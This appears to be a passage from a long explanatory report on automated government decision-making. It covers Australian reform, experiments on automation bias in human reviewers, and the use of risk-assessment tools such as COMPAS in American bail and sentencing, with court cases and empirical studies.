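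Sales's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021) warns that a conventional program will keep applying a law as written, even in a case its drafters did not foresee, where a judge or official could adapt it. The article therefore proposes that an expert commission of programmers, lawyers and ethicists examine important systems before agencies use them. The commission could see commercially secret code if it kept the code confidential.

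Huggins says Australia particularly needs such early checks. The constitution limits its federal courts to actual disputes, so they cannot advise an agency in advance whether a program applies a statute correctly. By the time somebody sues, the program may have decided thousands of cases. The code also needs continual updates to stay correct, since parliament amended the main social security statute an average of about once a month between 2013 and 2017.

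### Australian reform in 2026

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted these recommendations in 2023 and consulted on a framework. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is to lead the work. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the framework was among the government's AI safety priorities in July 2026.

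On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would leave the existing deeming clauses in place to authorise automation, but add conditions for using them. Agencies would have to assess a system's risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. The bill would also forbid automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.

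That last rule resembles the German test and would add a limit that section 495A now lacks. The rule would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because calculating an overpayment involves no discretion. The bill's risk assessments and its ban on unlawful automation would have been more relevant, if the assessors had asked where the fortnightly figures came from.

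## 1999–2026: Experiments on how people treat machine advice

Many of the laws described so far depend on somebody noticing when software gets a case wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people do this, at first in simulated cockpits and later with decisions about defendants, job applicants and borrowers. Their experiments also bear on why people defer to computers. A reviewer may accept a wrong answer because they believe the computer is neutral, because they are busy, or because they defer to advice from any source.

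### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

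The aid prompted correctly on 88 of 100 events, gave no prompt on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Missing an event because the aid gave no prompt is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction is an error of commission. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The unaided group's score on the last six events is inferred from its total.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
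|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall because the aid was usually right. If people kept behaving this way, the aid would remain useful until it failed on about 20 of every 100 events. An agency could therefore truthfully report that software had made its staff more accurate, even though the staff were missing more than half of the software's mistakes.

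On average, the students underestimated how often the aid gave the right instruction, putting it at about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Even so, those who believed the aid made them more accurate tended to commit more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.59 for commission), as did those who felt it took responsibility off them (0.44 and 0.66). These correlations come from only 39 people, who answered the questions after the flights, so it is unclear whether the beliefs or the errors came first.

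Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists the researchers' explanations. People take short cuts, make less effort when they share a task, and may treat a computer as an authority that is smarter than they are. Only the last explanation resembles a belief in machine objectivity. In a test the article describes, nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Afterwards, the same pilots said that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Reviewers' statements about trusting computers may therefore be a poor predictor of their behaviour.

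### Attention, training and a second pair of eyes

In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested ways to reduce errors. Half of the crews had two members, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Neither measure reduced errors. The second crew member also had arithmetic problems to solve, which may be why adding a person did not help. But a second official who checks benefit decisions will usually have other work too.

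Training helped a little. Students told they *could* check the aid followed an average of 3.8 of its six wrong instructions. Those told they *must* check it followed 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Students taught about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, followed 2.6. None of the training reduced errors of omission, so it seems easier to teach people to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing.

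In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and proposed that much of the problem lies in attention. People doing several tasks at once spend less time monitoring the one that a machine usually handles well, and they may look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it, though the follow-up experiment suggests that the right training can reduce one kind of error.

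On this account, a reviewer can miss a program's mistake without believing that computers are neutral. Lawmakers would help more by limiting caseloads, as the EDPS checklist suggests, than by telling officials that software makes mistakes.

### Bail and loans

A cockpit student can check a gauge to see whether the aid is wrong, but an official predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date has nothing comparable to check. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied this harder task with 554 members of the American public recruited online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw the score from a risk assessment tool. The researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do and paid bonuses for accuracy.

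The tool was about as accurate as those that American courts use. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not, it would rate the first as riskier about 67% of the time. Participants who saw its scores still made less accurate predictions than the tool. Their opinions of its accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to do.

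Green and Chen measured the influence of the score on the predictions for each defendant as

I = (t − c)/(r − c)

where t is the average prediction of people who saw the score, c is the average of those who did not, and r is the score itself. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, the tool puts it at 50%, and people who see the score say 42%. Then I is 12/20, or 0.6, which means that the score moved them 60% of the way.

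When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it pulled their predictions up 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the score for a black defendant. The tool did not use race, but the profiles mentioned it because a judge would normally know it, so people added a bias when they applied the score. The effect on one prediction could be small. For example, if the score raised an estimate from 30% to 40% for a white defendant, it would raise the same estimate to about 43% for a black defendant. But over thousands of hearings, some of these differences will determine whether a defendant is released or jailed.

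In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen repeated the bail task later in 2019 and added a loan task. They varied how they presented the score and when participants saw it. Almost every arrangement made people more accurate than they were without help. But no arrangement led people to rely on the score more when it was right than when it was wrong, and racial bias persisted throughout.

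A score can also change how people weigh the considerations in a decision. A judge deciding on bail has to weigh the risk of release against the defendant's liberty, and the score measures only the risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, examined whether seeing a score makes people give risk more weight than other values. Experiments with judges, law students and the public suggest that it does, which would be a problem even if the score were perfectly accurate.

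All the participants in the 2019 experiments were amateurs who faced no consequences beyond a bonus of up to a few dollars. Judges have more experience and more to lose, and field studies suggest that they often override risk scores.

### Is it the machine or the advice?

The cockpit experiment compared people who had a machine's advice with people who had none, so it could not show whether they would have followed a human adviser just as readily. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared machine and human advice in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants had to decide about teachers' employment contracts and were given a prediction that other information called into question. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

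In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The same was true in the second, with 904 participants, but people were more likely to follow a prediction from either source if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's social group. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, participants again did not favor the algorithm, and stereotypes made no difference. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made the officials more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm with discriminatory results and wrongly pursued thousands of families over childcare benefits.

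These results are the best evidence against belief in machine objectivity as the main cause of deference, since that belief should have led participants to favour the algorithm. They do not show that human review works, because someone who accepts bad advice from experts and computers alike will still approve the computer's mistakes. A short survey that shows participants the contrary information on the same page also removes the competition for attention that Parasuraman and Manzey thought so important.

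In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study of about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias in their choices, though their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation, which a law that only gives reviewers the power to disagree would not provide.

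Other recent experiments have used chatbots or imitated their biases. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) had 528 people choose between job applicants of different races. Participants chose all groups about equally when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When simulated recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues trained 44 doctors to use AI, then gave them diagnostic suggestions from a chatbot. Doctors who received only correct suggestions scored about 85%, compared with about 73% for those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases.

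AI models have improved greatly since then, and errors as frequent as those in the Pakistani trial would be unusual for a good system on routine cases. But fewer errors may also make reviewers less watchful. If a program is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches half of the mistakes, 5% of the final decisions are wrong. If a better program is wrong in 1% of cases, but the reviewer has grown used to agreeing and catches only a tenth of the mistakes, 0.9% of the final decisions are wrong. The public as a whole is much better off with the second program, but the people it wrongs are far less likely to have the mistake caught, and a right to human review is mainly meant to protect them.

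### Do people think algorithms are neutral?

Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli (2021) asked about neutrality more directly than the experiments described so far, which measured what people do with advice. They described decisions that had produced gaps between men and women or between racial groups, and varied only whether a person or an algorithm had made them. Participants were less likely to see bias when an algorithm had made the decision. They assumed that an algorithm applies its rules to everyone without regard to who they are, whereas a person notices whom they are judging. Members of the disadvantaged groups tended to make the same assumption.

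In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, with samples that included technology workers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2022) found that discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than the same discrimination by a person, mainly because people did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. Participants were also less likely to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm discriminated. Companies got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when their employees did.

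The two papers concern different senses of objectivity. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's participants saw the algorithm as consistent, and Bigman's saw it as disinterested. Both views have some merit, but neither quality makes an outcome fair. A program that deducts points for career breaks will apply the rule to everyone and still reject women more often than men. In many countries, the law can treat such a rule as discrimination even if nobody intended it, so courts may be less forgiving of algorithms here than the public is.

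Other research seems to contradict these findings. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. They called this "algorithm aversion". Green and Chen summarise it as people being less tolerant of an algorithm's errors than of other people's. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* also cites research suggesting that people find algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

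Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that ordinary people gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

Most of these results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Aversion appears mainly after people have seen an algorithm fail, so it concerns accuracy. Someone may refuse to bet on an algorithm's forecasts and still think it has no prejudices. People may also want a human to decide their own case because they want to be heard, regardless of which they think is less biased. But the findings rule out a general claim that the public trusts or distrusts machines. A legislator who cited public opinion as a reason to waive or require human review would need to say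 which question the public had answered.

### Rules that assume oversight works

Governments have written human oversight into many policies. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green, who also co-authored the bail experiments, surveys 41 such documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means or attach safeguards to them. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, including all ten on American risk tools for criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". They suggest that reviewers should be able to override the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information, but none defines "meaningful" precisely.

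Green argues that experiments undermine all three approaches. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial tools, because a person already makes the final decision. Officials with discretion often use it badly. Explanations of an algorithm's result are supposed to help reviewers understand it, but they can make reviewers trust the algorithm's wrong answers more. Once people have seen a score, they find it very hard to weigh other information properly.

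Green's second objection is that oversight rules make faulty tools seem legitimate. Austria's employment service praised the precision and objectivity of an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false face recognition match. The vendors blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who bought and sold the system were more responsible than the detective who used it.

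The Austrian case complicates the idea that a belief in machine objectivity leads to less human review. The agency defended its tool both by claiming it was objective and by promising human review. An official can require a human check while believing the machine is neutral, particularly if the check takes little effort and quietens critics.

Green would move the scrutiny earlier. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the task suits an algorithm and that the chosen one has passed rigorous tests. If staff are to oversee it, the agency would also need evidence that they can do so, first from experiments with the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. Green would ban some uses, such as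 face recognition by the police.

The proposal allows an algorithm to decide mostly or entirely alone when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. Only people should decide when the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would decide by default unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

The evidence supports human review somewhat more than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the advice. Defaulting to human decisions is also open to question, because an agency would have to prove that an algorithm improves its decisions but could keep using unaided officials without testing them. Meehl's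 comparisons of formulas and experts suggest that the officials should take the same test. Still, the central demand is hard to fault, since a government that relies on reviewers to catch errors can plant known errors in the files and count how many they catch.

### Why lawmakers add a person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers fall into a "MABA-MABA trap" when they add a person to an automated process and expect to get both the machine's consistency and the person's flexibility. They trace the problem to an old way of dividing work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each did better, such as routine and repetitive tasks for machines and improvising for people, to guide the design of air traffic control. Engineers came to call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

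They may instead get a slow process with human prejudice and a reviewer who cannot see what went wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made the accident worse by uncovering the reactor core, but an instrument had shown an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core. An official who reviews a benefit debt and can see only the program's averaged income is in a similar position.

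Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the person and the machine as one system, as regulators already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A law should also specify the person's role, because an agency required only to provide "human oversight" has to guess what that role is. Someone whose job is to correct errors needs time, information and training, while someone who is there so that an applicant can speak to a human being needs other skills and may do the job well without ever changing a result.

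Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, describes arrangements in which the person does almost nothing except take the blame. He calls this "quasi-automation", a process that would be fully automatic if a human did not rubber-stamp the results. In a partly self-driving car, the driver is legally responsible but may need 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. According to the border agency Frontex, guards at EU borders have 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner doubts that guards have much longer to assess an algorithm's suggestion that they search someone, and thinks they would almost always follow it. He bases that last claim on conversations with people who know the system and gives no count of searches.

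Wagner warns that rules for fully automated decisions do not apply to these cases. Under the EU guidelines on Article 22, however, they do apply, because rubber-stamped decisions count as solely automated. In practice, the traveller would have to prove what the guard did in those 12 seconds.

### What the experiments leave open about lawmakers

The participants in these studies were students, pilots, doctors, civil servants, business professionals and members of the public. None of the studies measured whether legislators believe machines are neutral. Bigman's results therefore do not show that legislators think algorithms are free of prejudice, or that such a belief led them to drop a human check. Legislators may share the public's intuitions, but they also hear from agencies, companies and campaigners, and have budgets to consider.

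Green's survey covers policy documents, so it does not fill the gap. It shows that policymakers rarely cite evidence that human oversight works. Green finds that their policies assume people can supervise algorithms, but a lawmaker could hold this belief about people while deeply distrusting machines. The European Commission did something similar in 1992, when it warned against computer results that seemed objective and then relied largely on human involvement as the safeguard.

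For new laws, researchers could test legislators' beliefs directly and fairly simply. They could show legislators two versions of a bill, one in which a clerk calculates a debt and one in which a program does, with the same error rate, and ask how much checking each debt should get before anyone has to pay it.

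## 2010–2026: Risk scores in American bail and sentencing

The bail experiments mostly used amateurs, but since 2010 American legislatures and courts have introduced risk assessment tools into real bail hearings, sentencing and prison release. Researchers can therefore compare what lawmakers expected of judges with what judges did.

### How the laws describe the tools

Kentucky's 2011 criminal justice reform act, *HB 463*, defined a pretrial risk assessment as an "objective, research based, validated assessment tool" for estimating how likely a defendant is to flee or commit a new crime before trial. For sentencing, it referred to "an actuarial tool scientifically proven to determine a person's risk to reoffend". Validation normally means comparing scores with what people went on to do. Neither definition specified who must make the comparison, how often, or how many errors are acceptable.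 The Act set stricter requirements for treatment programmes, ordering audits of their effectiveness and a way to defund those that failed twice.

Supporters of the reform distrusted judges' impressions, much as the Senate had distrusted loan officers' in 1976. The commentary *Pretrial Release and HB463* (2011) argued that courts should not be able to jail people before trial "based on a personal opinion". The Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy (2020), the state's public defenders, reported that in 135,151 cases from 2009 to 2011, defendants failed on release at similar rates in places that released many people and places that released few. This supports releasing more people, but it does not compare the tool's predictions with judges'.

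The U.S. *First Step Act of 2018* applies to people already in federal prison. It also uses the word "objective", defining a tool as "an objective and statistically validated method" of assessing risk, but it includes much more about testing. Every year the Attorney General must validate the tools statistically, publish the system and look for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. The Attorney General must also reduce these "to the greatest extent possible", and staff must show that they score prisoners consistently.

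The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018) would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. To count as validated, a tool had to be shown by research to be "accurate and reliable", and it had to "minimize bias". The definition did not include the word "objective". The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, would decide what validation meant. A panel of four experts and three judicial officers would decide which scores counted as low, medium or high, so the bill treated the cut-offs as a choice people had to make.

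The Model Penal Code is a set of recommended laws from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Its sentencing provisions, approved in 2017, reflect more scepticism about the tools than the statutes do. Reitz and Klingele, who helped draft the provisions, rate the best tools for predicting serious crime as "middling-to-fair" and some of those in use as "unforgivably bad" in *Workable Limits on Mass Punishment* (2019). They mainly want to use scores to keep low-risk people out of prison, because it is easier to identify people who will not commit a serious crime than people who will. If one in ten members of a group will commit a serious crime, predicting that a given member will not is right 90% of the time, even without a tool.

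| Text | Description of the tool | Testing | What a score can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011 | "objective, research based, validated" | Definition gives no standard | Inform the judge |
| Model Penal Code, 2017 | Actuarial | "sufficiently reliable" (2011 draft) | Let a judge go below a mandatory minimum |
| California, 2018 | "accurate and reliable" | Research, with details left to the Judicial Council | Free or hold someone before the first hearing |
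| First Step Act, 2018 | "objective and statistically validated" | Yearly, with published results | Speed up a prisoner's move out of prison |

McGarraugh (2013), in *Up or Out*, supported the Model Penal Code's draft but wanted the law to define "sufficiently reliable". "Validated" arguably needs a definition too, because a reader of the statute may assume that a validated tool is nearly always right, when a tool can pass a validation study by predicting somewhat better than chance.

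### Did the laws remove human review?

Kentucky's 2011 Act left the release decision to the judge. It required judges to release low-risk defendants without asking for money up front, but this duty depended on the risk the defendant posed, and the section on release did not mention the score. The Kentucky General Assembly's *HB 54* added a duty to consider the score in 2012, but a judge could still find a defendant with a low score dangerous.

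A Kentucky Supreme Court order that took effect in 2017 allowed low- and moderate-risk people charged with minor non-violent, non-sexual offences to be released without a judge's involvement. Adams Attorneys' *Kentucky Supreme Court Expands Availability of Pretrial Release* gives speed and saving resources for riskier defendants as the reasons, so efficiency explains the change better than a belief in machine objectivity.

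California's bill would have bypassed judges in some decisions to release or detain people. Pretrial officers would have released most low-risk people "without review by the court", though they still had to consider the facts of each case. Neither the officers nor a judge could release anyone assessed as high risk before the first court hearing. If a prosecutor asked for continued detention, the judge had to give the officers' assessment "significant weight" in deciding what to do until a full hearing. At that hearing, the judge needed clear and convincing evidence to keep the person in jail, but a high-risk rating combined with, for example, a recent conviction for a serious felony created a presumption in favour of detention.

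In federal prisons, a prisoner's risk category directly affects how soon they can leave. Under the First Step Act, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards home confinement or supervised release for every 30 days of approved programmes or activities. Those at minimum or low risk earn 15 days if their risk has not risen over two assessments. For 300 days of participation, a prisoner at the standard rate would earn 100 days of credit, and one at the higher rate would earn 150. The Act does not require an official to decide whether the second prisoner deserves the extra 50 days.

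The Model Penal Code would increase scrutiny of risk scores because it would move most decisions about risk from parole boards to courtrooms. McGarraugh describes a parole board that holds more than 30 hearings each working day, where prisoners have no lawyer and cannot see their risk report. At sentencing, defendants have a right to a lawyer, who can challenge the score or the tool.

Kentucky and California left contested cases to judges but gave them more reason to follow a risk score than to question it. Both states told judges to consider the assessment or give it weight, without telling them to ask how often it was wrong. Defendants had to raise that question themselves, first in Indiana and then in Wisconsin.

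### Malenchik and Loomis

In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court considered the case of Malenchik, who had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property. The trial judge had seen his result on a test for substance abuse and his score on the LSI-R, a 54-item questionnaire about matters such as criminal record, work and friends. Malenchik argued that nobody had shown the tools to be scientifically reliable.

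The court allowed judges to use the scores without that proof, because the usual rules on expert evidence do not apply at sentencing. It relied on published research that supported the tools. But it ruled that a score could not itself count as a reason for a longer or shorter sentence. A judge could use it to decide whether to suspend a sentence, how to design probation and what treatment to order.

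This distinction is hard to maintain. Suppose a judge settles on a four-year sentence based on the offence and criminal record, then refuses to suspend it because of a high risk score. The defendant goes to prison because of the score, even though it did not affect the length of the sentence.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) raised the further problem of a secret formula. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison. Northpointe, the developer, treated COMPAS's weighting of factors as a trade secret.

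Loomis argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could see his score and correct the answers behind it. For example, if the report had listed five earlier arrests when he had only two, he could have pointed that out. But neither he nor the judges could find out whether the formula gave too much weight to arrests or contained a programming error. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

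The court also rejected Loomis's complaints that COMPAS used his sex and based his score on group data. Men and women reoffend at different rates, so the court thought that including sex made the score more accurate. It accepted the use of group data because the judge had other information about Loomis himself.

Judges in Wisconsin may use COMPAS to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether someone can safely live under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis lost partly because the trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that anyone can know whether a score changed their own decision.

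Reports that contain a COMPAS score must now carry five written warnings:

1. The developer has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
2. The score describes a group of similar people and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend.
3. Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
4. Nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's own population, and tools need continual monitoring as populations change.
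5. The developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not intend it for sentencing.

*Punishing Risk* (2018) points out that the creators of other risk assessment tools also explicitly warn against using them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It criticises the American Law Institute for endorsing the tools for sentencing anyway.

The court's warnings show that it did not share the belief that a score is neutral because a formula produced it. But an unsigned 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that the warnings give judges no guidance on how much to discount a score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders' risk still does not know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 4.

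### Ewert and Idaho's transparency law

The Supreme Court of Canada made the government responsible for testing its risk tools. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess his risk. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority held that the service had broken a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known since 2000 about concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, and had kept using them without finding out whether they did.

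Ewert won this part of the case without proving that the tools were biased, but his constitutional claims failed because he had no such proof. The Wisconsin court told judges that nobody had tested COMPAS on the local population but still let them use it, whereas the Canadian court held that the service's failure to check its tools was itself unlawful. The rulings differed less in practice, because the Canadian court only declared that the service had broken the law and did not order it to stop using the tools.

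Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk tools opens the records behind them to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants can see the calculations and data behind their own scores, and developers cannot use trade secrecy to block them. Loomis could not have used such a law to get the weights behind his score, because it covers pretrial tools and his score was used at sentencing. Legislators also dropped an earlier requirement that tools be shown to be free of bias before use, so the law allows researchers to test for bias but does not require anyone to do so.

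### COMPAS and race

COMPAS became nationally known in May 2016, two months before the *Loomis* ruling, when the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The reporters compared each person's score with any new charges over the next two years. The table treats medium and high scores as "higher risk", as ProPublica did.

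| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low score among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended overall | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than black ones to have been rated low risk. Northpointe replied that the score was equally predictive for both groups, since a higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for a black defendant as for a white one. Both were right about the data, for the same arithmetical reason as in the invented two-group example.

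Like the early parole scores, the figures depend on policing, because "reoffended" here means that police caught and charged someone again. The third row cannot show whether police charged black residents more readily for the same conduct.

A judge or legislature that uses COMPAS still has to decide which kind of equality matters, although supporters had promoted such tools as a way to avoid these arguments. *Connecting the Dots*, a white paper that uses COMPAS as its example, cites decades of research in favour of "a more scientifically objective approach" to sentencing.

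For federal prisons, the First Step Act in effect chooses a test of fairness close to Northpointe's. It requires the Attorney General to compare reoffending rates among "similarly classified prisoners" and does not mention the error rates that concerned ProPublica. The Justice Department released its tool, PATTERN, in July 2019 (National Institute of Justice, 2021). The department made the required comparison in a review published in December 2021, which found that PATTERN overstated the risk of reoffending for many black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, though it understated the risk of violence for some.

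### The strongest case for the tools

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three other researchers asked whether an algorithm could have made better bail decisions than New York City's judges. They used records of about 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted who would miss court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

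Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others although their cases are similar. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm can pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the remaining 80 can be compared with the strict judge's 80. Both groups were released, so their behaviour is known. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, it chose better than the strict judge.

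By this method, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

These are large gains, and they rest on measured accuracy rather than on faith in machines. They also suggest that judges deciding unaided jailed many people unnecessarily. But in the simulation the algorithm chose whom to jail, while the laws in Kentucky and elsewhere only gave judges a score. The tools in use are also usually much simpler than this algorithm, often a checklist of about ten items. Whether judges could achieve similar gains depends on how they use the scores.

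### What judges did with the scores

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases from before and after the 2011 reform. If judges had followed the recommendations that came with the scores, 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without having to pay bail, but judges granted this to only 29% at the first bail decision. The reform changed how judges set bail, but it increased releases only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose slightly.

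In the 1990s Virginia's legislature asked for a tool that could keep the least risky 25% of prison-bound drug and property offenders out of prison, and courts across the state began using one in 2002. Reitz and Klingele cite Virginia as proof that the approach can work. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after courts adopted the tool, and for people just above and below the cut-off. They found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell and no clear fall in imprisonment overall.

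Age explains part of the disappointing results in Virginia. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges are often more lenient with them because they consider young people less blameworthy. A lenient judge may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that the lesser blame mattered more. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research may therefore have overstated how badly judges predict. This objection applies less to the New York simulation, because the law there allowed judges to consider only one risk, though they may have had other aims too.

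*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Alex Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges setting bail were more likely to override the recommendation of release for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in whiter counties also changed their practice more after the reform, so white defendants gained more from it statewide. A tool that treated both groups alike could therefore still widen the gap between them.

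These studies compare periods or places, so other changes could have affected their results. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that avoids this problem. It randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score based on nine facts about age, charge and record, in each of 1,891 cases. Seeing the score made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men the score rated risky, but the evidence was only suggestive.

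Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues later analyzed the same trial and found that automatically following the score's recommendations would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, with or without the score. The New York simulation tested a large statistical model rather than a simple checklist like this one, which may be why it found an improvement over judges. A legislature therefore cannot cite the New York gains as a reason to trust a different tool in its own courts.

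### Do overrides show that judges think for themselves?

Kentucky's judges frequently overrode the tool's scores and did not treat it as a neutral authority, even though the state's statute called it objective. These overrides are strong evidence against the claim that judges simply defer to scores.

Overriding a risk score can make a decision worse. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 90 of 100 defendants, and 9 of those 90 would miss court. A judge who overrides 60 of the recommendations at random will, on average, set money bail for 6 of the 9, but also for 54 people who would have turned up anyway. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) measured how well bail judges did when they overrode an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in those cases, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because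 they made better use of information it lacked.

A score can also influence a judge who often rejects it. In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky cases with and without an explicit recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from blame, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a violent crime. A judge can defer to a score in this way without believing that it is right.

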